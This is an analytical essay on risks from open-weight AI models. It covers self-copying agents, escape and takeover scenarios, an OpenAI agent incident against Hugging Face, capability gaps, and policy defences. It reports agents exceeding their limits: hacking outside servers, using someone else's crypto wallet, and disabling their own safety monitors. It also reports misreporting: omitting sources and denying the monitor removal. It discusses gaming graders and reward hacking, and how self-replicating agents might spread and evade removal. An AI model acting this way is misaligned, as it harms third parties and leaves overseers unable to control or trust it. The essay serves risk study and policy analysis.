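The machines in this experiment were easy targets. Each had one simple weakness, which the agent knew where to find, and none of the defences a company would normally have. Each also had chips that could run the model. Few machines that an agent can reach over the internet have such chips, and Air and colleagues think finding suitable ones is probably the main obstacle outside a laboratory. They didn't test whether an agent could find them.

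An agent could rent a machine instead. The smaller Qwen models run on a single Nvidia A100 chip, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $17,500 a year for each copy. The forum post *Personality Self-Replicators*, from early 2026, describes agents that try to earn money through prediction markets, odd jobs and new digital currencies. Many fail and some succeed, though real earnings are hard to separate from hype. An agent can work for far less money than a person, but it has to find customers and, unless its owner has given it a bank account, get paid without one.

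RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers obtaining resources, copying weights, setting up a model and staying active. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model from early 2025, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. However, the tests score each skill separately, and an escaped agent would need all of them in sequence. The tests also don't measure how long an open model could cover its own running costs.

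### Whether copies would outpace removal

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025), a test of self-replication, grades how well a model makes a copy separately from how well the copy persists. The distinction matters for the chain across three continents because nobody was trying to remove the copies, and the researchers ended the experiment themselves.

Air and colleagues argue that the agents would be hard to remove. The agents took 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy, while the typical company takes ten days to notice an intruder. They also set up each copy a little differently, so defenders couldn't look for one fixed pattern. But moving a model means sending an enormous file and then keeping expensive chips busy, which the chips' owner may notice.

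A simple calculation shows what spreading depends on. Write *n* for the average number of suitable machines that a copy attacks before somebody removes it, and *s* for its chance of success with each. The average number of new copies that each copy makes is then:

*R* = *n* × *s*

If *R* is above 1, the number of copies tends to grow. If it is below 1, the outbreak dies out after an average of 1 / (1 − *R*) agents, including the first. To bring *R* above 1, each copy would have to attack just over three suitable machines at a success rate of 33 per cent, or about 17 at 6 per cent. Ten days is easily long enough to attack that many. But the laboratory results provide a lot of evidence about *s* and almost none about *n*. If each copy found only one suitable machine on average, even the 33 per cent rate would give an average outbreak of about one and a half agents.

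An agent also has to try to escape. Air and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as models' measured ability to self-replicate rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. In another experiment, over half of the models attempted it when researchers put them under pressure and gave them control of a group of servers. Mara could order her agent to copy itself, or give it a goal, such as making money, that more copies would help it reach.

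### Copying only the instructions

An agent may not need to move its model to escape. A large model's weights can fill a terabyte, but one agent differs from another in a few text files that contain its instructions, a description of its character and its memory. *Personality Self-Replicators* puts the essential files at about 50 kilobytes for one popular kind of agent. Even with a long history added, they are about a millionth of the size of the weights. The program that runs the agent is free.

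In the post's harmless example, Alice tells her agent to copy itself to a rented server. While she sleeps, the agent uses her account to rent one, installs the program, sends its files across and starts the second agent. Both agents now have the same character and aims, and both get their answers from a model on a company's computers. This is also the most likely explanation for the copies that Mara couldn't find. She had given her agent a server and a payment account, so it could have rented another server without hacking anything.

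Such agents could also evolve. They can edit their own files, and any change that helps an agent spread will appear in more copies, even if nobody intended it. The post compares this to chain letters, which spread just as well when they are false.

An agent of this kind could still be stopped, because it depends on a model it doesn't control. In early 2026, only the most capable models could keep an agent working for long, and a few companies ran them. If those companies recognised and blocked the agent's requests, it would stop working, though its files would survive. Hosting companies could also shut down its servers, and payment firms could freeze its money.

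*Personality Self-Replicators* replies that the files work with any model, so a blocked agent can switch to another provider and eventually to an open model. That has since become more realistic. The agents in the hacking campaign that NorForge found seem to have relied partly on an open model, and they could keep working for most of a day.

Open weights don't completely remove the dependence, because someone's computer still has to run them. An agent that pays a hosting service can lose its account too, and one that runs the weights itself again needs powerful chips. Still, if only a few companies offered the model, they could agree to block the agent, whereas with open weights it needs only one host that doesn't check. Open weights also help an agent move its whole model to another computer. In some experiments by Air and colleagues, the agent worked out that the weights were publicly available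 and downloaded them on the new computer instead of copying them over.

According to the post, shutting down such an agent could be anything from simple to very difficult. The post also predicts limited harm, mainly scams, spam and stolen computing power, and describes these agents as unlikely to threaten humanity's survival.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence of agents escaping their operator's control comes from OpenAI, which has far more skill than Mara. In July 2026, it was testing how well several models could hack. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it ran them in test environments that were supposed to have no internet access.

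According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble had started two months earlier, in May, when agents in training began leaving notes for one another in an internal software store. By the end of that month, some had reached the internet through it. On 27 June a security alert led staff to this activity, but the team on duty advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' heavy use crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI cleaned it up over the next two days and resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found new ways to reach the internet and leave messages.

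*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what happened next. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face to look for information about the test. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of its servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its systems and downloaded private code.

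No person told them to do this. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents quickly found a way to produce the right answers without doing the work. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to also check their method, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the program. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check the method, so the attack gained them nothing.

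Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses AI to pick out suspicious events, detected the break-in. The company removed the intruders, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords. When it disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it didn't know who was responsible or whether the agents were using a closed or open model.

OpenAI didn't know either. Its first statement, on 21 July, said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the company learned of the breach about a week after it happened. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer. An alert on 19 July concerned different activity, inside OpenAI's own network, and staff connected it to the breach the next day, when the two companies compared stolen passwords.

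By then the attack had mostly ended by itself. Wijk and colleagues found that activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July, partly because many of the agents had reached the end of their runs. But agents were still active inside OpenAI on 19 July, when a different model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. An agent can therefore contribute to harm after its run ends if it leaves behind something that another agent can use.

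OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July and deleted 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every model in the family responsible, but it found another on 29 July. A leading AI company, with help from outside specialists, therefore took nine days to turn off its own models on its own computers.

### OpenAI's other cases

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. Some involve things a runaway agent would need.

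Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* describes a model that needed digital currency for a task and couldn't get it in the permitted way. The model found somebody else's wallet, considered in its reasoning whether using it was right, and spent the currency anyway. These were test tokens with no real value. The model's final report omitted their source, and OpenAI discovered the case three months later.

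Another model, asked to look for public information, got into an organisation's internal system and changed it. It still had access after its changes were reversed, and it downloaded 147,451 rows of private data without reporting the download. This is a small example of an agent surviving removal, though the model was trying to finish a search and had no evident plan to stay.

A third case resembles the evolution that *Personality Self-Replicators* warns about. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* reports that an unreleased model added instructions to its own notes telling itself to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of such editing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. An agent that passes its notes on to a copy of itself would also pass on these instructions, without any change to the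 model's weights.

In October, two agents weakened the systems monitoring them. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that one was told not to send messages on the company's chat service and took this as permission to turn off safety alerts. The other removed its own monitor while copying code, then denied it. OpenAI couldn't say whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to avoid monitoring.

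Agents also tried unsuccessfully to hack the US Education Department's website, and used login details they had found online to collect data from the Census Bureau's website. *OpenAI's systems meddled with US government sites after going rogue* reports that agents from Anthropic, Meta and Google have misbehaved as well, and that the developers always found out afterwards. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that by late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected them. Anthropic, Meta and Google traced their incidents to misconfigured test environments that had internet access. Meta said that Irregular, the outside firm testing its model, had made the mistake.

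OpenAI warned that these cases don't show how often its models misbehave, because investigators found them by searching an enormous amount of agent activity for the worst behavior. In most of them, an agent took a forbidden shortcut to finish a task. No agent in the cases described here set itself up elsewhere and kept going for its own sake.

### What carries over to an amateur

Mara could very well lose control of her agent the way OpenAI did. OpenAI's staff had monitoring, written procedures and a security team, and they still let the test continue after an early alert. Mara has none of these, and she was away from her computer. She could read her agent's reasoning, as OpenAI's investigators did, but she would have to think of doing so and know what to look for. Even experts may find this harder in future. Fortune (2026) reports that the written reasoning of Astra, OpenAI's next model,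 revealed much less about possible misbehaviour.

The cause of the OpenAI incident also applies to Mara's agent. OpenAI's agents had a goal that they couldn't reach honestly, a lot of time, and fewer safeguards than usual. Mara told her agent to earn as much money as possible, a goal with no natural stopping point, and she removed its refusals herself. A runaway agent can appear without anyone wanting one, just as the attack on Hugging Face happened although nobody at OpenAI wanted it.

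The model that led the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some agents could reason at far greater length than OpenAI's customers can pay for. Together, the agents achieved things that none would have managed alone, with some deliberately risking their own tasks to collect information for the rest. An amateur with a few rented chips wouldn't have the computing power to run a group of that size.

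Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, thinks this difference matters less than people assume. In his Foreign Policy essay *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, he argues that nothing in the incident is exclusive to the leading companies' models. An agent's abilities depend on the program around the model as well as the model itself, and a smaller open model with a better program can match a stronger one. His example is the Czech company Aisle, which used a smaller, cheaper model to reproduce some of the results of Anthropic's Mythos in finding software flaws. He also points to Kimi K3 and estimates that US companies are ahead by a few months, if they lead at all.

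Schneier was writing before OpenAI published its full report, and his example of finding a flaw covers only one part of the July attack, which took days of coordinated work by hundreds of agents. In the copying experiment, the best open model did as well as GPT-5.4 but was far behind Claude Opus 4.6. Even GLM-5.3, which came out after his essay, completed only a few of Irregular's simulated attacks. His claim was probably a little early in August 2026, but it should come true soon. OpenAI expects that open models "will soon reach comparable capabilities".

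OpenAI could stop the agents in this incident because they all ran on its computers, and it could then restrict access to the model's weights. If the agents had been using an open model, restricting one company's copy would not have stopped them, and somebody would have had to find each machine running them.

### A program that spread by mistake

A person's error has let a program spread out of control before. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. He meant it to spread quietly, so it checked whether a machine already had a copy. But Morris worried that administrators would fake a "yes" to keep it out, so he made it install itself anyway one time in seven. This was far too often, and machines filled up with copies until they could do little else. The worm is usually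 estimated to have reached about 6,000 computers, around a tenth of the internet.

Morris tried to undo the damage but, like Mara, could no longer stop what he had started. A friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so disrupted that few people saw them in time.

But Morris was a skilled programmer who wrote the worm himself. An amateur today could start an agent with a sentence and make an equivalent mistake in its wording. The worm used a small, fixed set of methods, so programmers at several universities could take it apart and share repairs within days. An agent can try something else when a method stops working, as the one that crossed three continents did with each new machine, so it is harder to stop with a single repair.

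The error of 1988 also limited the harm. Morris' worm spread faster than he intended, which made it impossible to ignore. It would have lasted much longer if it had spread more slowly. A runaway agent that copied itself too fast would also be noticed, through large bills and busy machines. An agent that uses few resources and does nothing obviously illegal is more worrying. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that it would look like any other small program that sends requests to a model.

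### From a nuisance to a takeover

People have failed to get rid of harmful software before. In 2021, police and prosecutors from eight countries seized servers and made arrests to shut down Emotet, a program that criminals used to break into computers. Within a year it was spreading again. Emotet cost its victims a lot of money, but it didn't stop governments from functioning. A runaway agent could likewise survive for years without getting any closer to a takeover.

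*Personality Self-Replicators* assumed that an agent able to copy its entire model would be much more dangerous, because a model advanced enough to do that might also be able to take over. The experiments published a few months later make this doubtful. Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on some home computers, can copy itself to a badly protected machine, but nobody thinks it could seize power. Copying turned out to be one of the easier skills, so an agent that can do it may still lack nearly all the others needed to take over.

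To take over, agents would need to hold something that people couldn't take back without unacceptable harm. OpenAI's agents had administrator access inside two companies, but both companies could rebuild the machines. Agents would have a stronger hold if a hospital system or a power grid depended on them and switching them off would do more damage than leaving them on. In "Agentic Mess", the agent gains control this way, when people hand over their infrastructure to get the power back on.

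The agents would also have to keep pursuing the same aim for a long time. The July attack is mixed evidence on this. Agents running the same model cooperated without anyone asking them to, and over 90 per cent of the 533 active on the message board during the main attack quickly joined in. That weakens the comforting idea that rogue AIs would be as isolated from one another as human psychopaths. But OpenAI had trained the main model to work in groups, and the agents still got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Their shared aim was to pass a test. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, nevertheless called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one.

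Finally, an agent would need to defeat people who were actively fighting it with AIs of their own. No open model has shown anything like that ability. But an agent that survived as a nuisance could grow more capable by switching to a better model whenever a developer published one. An agent running on GLM-5.2, for example, could have gained the hacking ability of GLM-5.3 two months later by downloading the new model.

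## Whether society's defences would hold

Open models lag behind closed ones, which gives security teams and governments some time to prepare for each dangerous new ability. Once open models have that ability, defences need to work even when the attacker has the model.

### How long defenders have

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the open-closed gap by counting the days between a public closed model first scoring at least as well as an open model and the open model's weights coming out. The best open model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after the closed model it matched, Claude Fable 5.1. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The gap grows daily until somebody publishes a stronger open model, so any single figure soon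 goes out of date.

Other estimates use different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the group's own measurements, including Barry's measurement of hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The American and British government evaluators, CAISI and AISI, tested GLM-5.2 separately. CAISI compared its general and hacking abilities with those of closed models, while AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking.

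| Ability | Measured by | Open model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 by 3 December |
| General | Raschka | Kimi K3 | 95 days at release |
| General | Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best US open model | 175 days at release |
| General | Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| General | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
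| Hacking | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| Hacking | AISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on simulated networks |
| Hacking | Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The shortest estimates of how far open models lag behind may be too low. A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts open models 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can prepare a model for a public benchmark, deliberately or not, so private benchmarks are probably a better guide to how the model would handle an unfamiliar problem.

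All of these figures are measured from the public release of a closed model. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. That would give the companies more time to prepare, but it would help a hospital or a software maker only if the companies shared what they had found.

The gap could also widen. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that Chinese models, which include most of the best open ones, might fall up to nine months behind. The US had tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and US developers had made it harder to train other models on their models' outputs. This is a forecast, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had come out weeks earlier with one of the smallest gaps on record. Still, it suggests that governments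 can affect how long defenders have to prepare.

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview shows what defenders can do before open models catch up. In April 2026, the company gave the model only to selected security teams. According to Fasano and colleagues, those teams found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 made a model of similar ability available to anyone, about five months later. AISI had warned in July that it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would make the same jump in ability as Mythos Preview. Within weeks, an open model nearly did, at least in building working attacks.

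Finding a software flaw protects nobody until the software's maker has written a fix and users have installed it. The fix can also help an attacker, because it shows where the flaw was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users hadn't yet received them. Software makers could reduce this risk by shortening the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it.

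The gap therefore matters only relative to the time a defence takes. If the gap is *G* months and a defence takes *D* months to put in place, people are exposed for *D* − *G* months, or not at all if *D* is smaller. With a gap of four months, a company that installs every fix within a month is not exposed, but a hospital that won't replace a vulnerable machine for three years is exposed for 32 months.

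### Testing before release

A developer can keep dangerous weights out of circulation only until it publishes them. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, before the weights were out, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint test of the model's hacking ability.

On 41 tasks about attacking a browser's inner workings, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, the most serious outcome. The best US models did so on 20 tasks on average. In a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, Kimi K3 completed all the steps in one of its ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone told it to and gave it a way in.

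Two governments were able to test a Chinese model within a week of its launch, which is encouraging. But they called the results preliminary, tested only its hacking abilities, and had no power to delay the release. The model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai thought GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says that vetted security partners took part. The controls turned out to be weak, and two weeks isn't long enough for most organisations to fix much.

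*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* favours releasing models in stages, so that developers can see how people use a limited version and change their plans while they still can. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that the wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights has generally grown, increasingly for commercial reasons and less for safety reviews. The extra months help defenders whatever the motive, provided they can use the model in the meantime.

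Tests can also overstate a model's ability to find flaws. The security firm Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model remembered from training had contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Some of its success may have come from recognising the original code, which wouldn't help with software it had never seen. The model also repeatedly reproduced code from memory after the researchers explicitly told it not to. That matters for the runaway agent, because a model that breaks a plain rule to get the right answer in a test may also break rules when it has access to somebody's payment account.

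Few developers have publicly followed OpenAI's example with gpt-oss and tested an altered version too, which takes money and expertise.

Somebody also has to decide what result is bad enough to stop a release. Tse and colleagues argue that the limits should be stricter for open models, because nobody can undo a wrong decision to publish, but they note that nobody has yet set out limits specifically for these models. In their own method, they consider where people will use a model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope. By that reasoning, a model that is too dangerous to publish in April might be acceptable in December if people had fixed the flaws it could exploit.

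Developers still mostly decide for themselves whether to check a model before release. The White House has a voluntary framework for checking the hacking ability of leading models, but according to The Next Web, it so far doesn't cover open models, for which a check before release matters most.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can try to avoid teaching a model a dangerous skill, instead of teaching it to refuse. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express reports that the company removed data about hacking from both the text the model learned from and the tasks it practised on, while keeping general programming. Moonshot said it didn't want to publish weights that pushed hacking ability beyond what any existing model could do.

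On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 per cent, while a similar version without these measures scored 90.5 per cent. The measures doubled the share of points it missed, but it could still do most of the test and did better than Kimi K3. Both versions scored near the top, so a harder test might show a bigger difference. Moonshot compared the two versions as built, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the missing skill someone could restore by buying some computing time.

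Filtering would probably have a modest effect in computer security, because a model that understands programs well enough to repair them also understands a lot about how they fail. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* treats whether filtering can limit harmful abilities so closely tied to useful ones as an open question, and gives attack and defence in computer security as its example.

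The same paper reports better results in biology, where several experiments greatly reduced what models knew about topics relevant to weapons. The effects of filtering seem to last best when it removes a whole technical field. It works less well for very narrow scientific topics, and it doesn't produce a lasting tendency to refuse. One form of filtering was ineffective when Wallace and colleagues tried it on gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish how much they removed or how, so it's hard to tell why some attempts work and others don't.

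The best-known success is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained fairly small models from scratch without text that might help with biological weapons. The models still lacked most of this knowledge after the team trained them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, and they resisted this training more than ten times better than models protected by earlier methods. Their other abilities didn't suffer. But they could still use dangerous information when given it, for instance through a search tool.

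Filtering a model's training data protects only against knowledge that is hard to find elsewhere, because agents usually have a search tool. Much of the improvement in OpenAI's altered gpt-oss came from web browsing. Fortunately, a model can't look up practical knowledge that nobody has written down.

Filtering training data takes little computing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* describes one method that used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model. That method also threw out many harmless documents, which is a drawback for a developer who wants the model to be good at biology. Filters have to work in many languages, and a developer may discover a mistake only at the end of a training run costing millions. Nobody knows how much of the missing knowledge a very capable model could work out from harmless material.

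Training finished models to resist harmful fine-tuning has worked less well. Casper, who worked on both papers, and his co-authors accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard. The realistic aim is to make undoing safeguards expensive, which would help a lot against Mara but very little against a government laboratory.

Filtering also helps only if nearly every developer of strong open models does it, because people could otherwise download an equally capable unfiltered model.

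### Hosting sites, chips and DNA orders

A site that distributes a model can still remove it after release. In June 2022, Hugging Face blocked access to GPT-4chan, an open model that a YouTuber had fine-tuned on posts from a notoriously hateful message board, but people had already downloaded it and copies remained available elsewhere. Hugging Face doesn't seem to remove models just because they lack refusals, since it hosts thousands of altered models. One reason to allow them is that security teams and researchers use them too. A site could still hide such models from searches, ask people to identify themselves before downloading the most capable ones, or remove any trained for a plainly criminal purpose. These measures would deter casual users more than determined ones.

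Once a model exists, limits on computing power offer less protection than one might hope. AISI ran models through long simulated attacks and estimated the cost at the developers' advertised prices. A full run cost about $85 with the closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek didn't get as far. These amounts are too small for a cloud company to recognise an attacker by the size of the bill.

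Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the best models of up to a year before. If that still holds, people who can rent powerful chips get an ability several months after it first appears in a closed model, and people with a good gaming computer get it within about a year. Checks on cloud customers work only between those two points, before people can run such models at home.

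US export rules on chips may lengthen the open-closed gap, but they do nothing about the models that people have already downloaded.

In biology, an attacker also needs things that no model can supply. Many companies that make DNA to order check each request against lists of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening works whichever model gave the advice, even if its refusals have been removed. But screening has largely been voluntary, and an attacker needs only one careless supplier. Making it compulsory would probably be one of the easiest ways to reduce the risk from open models, because it requires no agreement about the models themselves.

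### What the law can do

Mara's agent committed fraud, and laws against fraud, breaking into computers and making biological weapons apply whether or not someone used an AI. These laws may deter people who expect to be identified, and the two hackers whose records became public were careless enough that they were quite likely to be identified. The laws don't deter someone who wants to die in the attack, or someone like Mara who doesn't know that her agent will break the law.

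Laws on modifying models are weaker. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally counts as its new provider, with a provider's duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. For a model that cost $100 million to train, that would be tens of millions of dollars, far more than anyone needs to spend on removing refusals. The threshold sensibly spares a law firm that fine-tunes a model to draft contracts, but it also leaves out nearly everyone who might remove a model's safeguards.

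A lower threshold would apply to millions of harmless users and be almost impossible to enforce on private computers. A law could instead target people who publish models altered for crime or sell access to them, because they have to be visible to find customers. For example, the start-up in Palo Alto that offers a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its safeguards has a name, an office and investors, so a government could require it to check who its customers are.

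Licences offer little protection. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets people use and change the model for almost any purpose. A stricter licence would let Z.ai sue a business that broke its terms, but a criminal would ignore it.

The Indian Express reports that in the autumn of 2026 China proposed to ban the export of AI technology that generates malicious software and to restrict tools that help find software flaws. The proposal was still open for comment. If the authorities counted publishing a model's weights as an export, the rules could affect most of the world's strongest open models. Otherwise, they would mainly affect companies selling specialised security tools.

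### Attack and defence in cybersecurity

These defences will let some attackers through, so a lot depends on how well the targets are secured. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attacks using AI agents had risen markedly since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with resold access to closed ones. The agency had seen existing kinds of attack become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but it had seen no new kinds, and it thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks.

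This is reassuring about what organisations could do, but many still leave basic weaknesses in place, as the attack on security equipment in 55 countries showed. Suppose agents attack 10,000 organisations, and breach 1 per cent of the 8,000 that follow good practice and 40 per cent of the 2,000 that don't. There would be 880 breaches, 800 of them at organisations that don't follow good practice. If 9,500 followed good practice, there would be 295 breaches at the same rates. These numbers are invented, but the calculation suggests that ordinary security work could offset a large increase in attacks.

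In a test of AI hacking ability, Kimi K3 took over a simulated network in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and AISI says the same of its other simulated networks. An open model that can take over such a network is a serious problem for a small firm with nobody in charge of security, but nobody has shown that it could do the same to a well-run bank.

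Defenders can also use open models, as Hugging Face did when closed models refused to help it investigate its break-in. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention, and the networking company Cisco has released open models that search code for flaws. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. That is true of a good repair or detection program, which people can copy for free.

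Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thought Delangue was overstating the case. He said attackers move faster than defenders: a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital can't. Each man is probably right, but about different organisations. Hugging Face was free to rebuild its machines, but a hospital may have to keep using an old scanner that its maker no longer updates, because patients can't wait for a replacement.

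Open models will probably help well-staffed defenders a lot and badly staffed ones much less, at least until the badly staffed ones can buy a product that does the work for them. In the meantime, amateurs are likely to cause a great many ordinary breaches. A catastrophe would require an attack on a system that many people depend on and nobody can quickly restore, and the organisations that run such systems vary widely in how careful they are.

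### Why biology may differ

Defences in biology are slow, as Amodei argued, whereas a software maker can send one repair to a billion machines. The first COVID-19 vaccines were extraordinarily fast, yet they reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and most of the world waited longer. Work on a vaccine for a new virus also can't start until someone has identified the virus, so even a long lag between closed and open models wouldn't give people time to make one in advance.

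Governments could invest in defences that work against many diseases, such as stocks of good masks, cleaner indoor air and regular monitoring for unfamiliar infections. These take years and large budgets, so governments would have to start long before any open model became dangerous. A failed defence also does more harm in biology than in cybersecurity, because one infected person can infect others who had nothing to do with the original target, while a breach at one company leaves the next as well protected as before.

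On the other hand, biology has stronger defences before an attack. Filtering seems to work better there than in hacking, an attacker needs materials that suppliers can refuse to provide, and most novices still fail at the laboratory work. In hacking, the early barriers are weak, but people can repair the damage and learn from it. This suggests that society should focus more on prevention in biology, including before models are released, and more on quick repair in computer security. A single rule for all open models would probably be too strict for one field or too loose for the other.

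It is also unclear how much time defenders have in biology. The gaps that AISI and Barry measured are for hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its results. Even with a general gap of three months, the gap in the skills that matter for a weapon might be much longer or shorter.

### Whether the world could restrict open weights

If the later defences look too weak, the alternative is to stop the most dangerous weights from being released anywhere. As Dickson argued, one country can't do this alone. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* calls Chinese developers the global default for open models. By one estimate that @IT reports, Chinese models' share of companies' use of OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in July 2026. A US ban on American open models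 would leave nearly all of the strongest open models available.

The Manhattan Institute proposes almost the opposite. US companies would be exempt from competition law so that they could cooperate on security, and in return they would regularly publish capable open models that had passed independent risk tests. That might draw honest businesses away from untested models, but attackers would still choose whichever model was most useful to them.

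China would therefore have to agree to any restriction that worked. It has reasons to refuse. According to @IT, it sees open models as a way to reach its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and supports their developers through a state fund of about $8 billion. But Moonshot's filtering, Z.ai's delay and the draft export rules suggest that people in China worry about the same dangers, at least in hacking. An agreement limited to a few abilities that frighten every government seems much more achievable than a general ban on open weights.

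How much surveillance a ban on open models would need depends on what it forbids. To stop new releases above some level of ability, governments would have to watch the companies that can train such models. These companies are few and need enormous data centres, so inspectors could monitor them without looking at anyone's private computer. To get rid of weights that people already have, governments would have to search homes, offices and private servers worldwide for files that anyone can copy and rename. That would come close to the surveillance that Bostrom considered for the worst cases and Bengio rejected.

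The milder kind of restriction gets harder to enforce over time. If training costs fell as fast as Chan and colleagues supposed, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1 million five years later. Governments would then have to monitor thousands of universities and small companies to enforce the same limit. The restriction would have given society five years to prepare, and how much that helped would depend on whether anyone had used the time to screen DNA orders, replace old hospital machines and stock up on masks.
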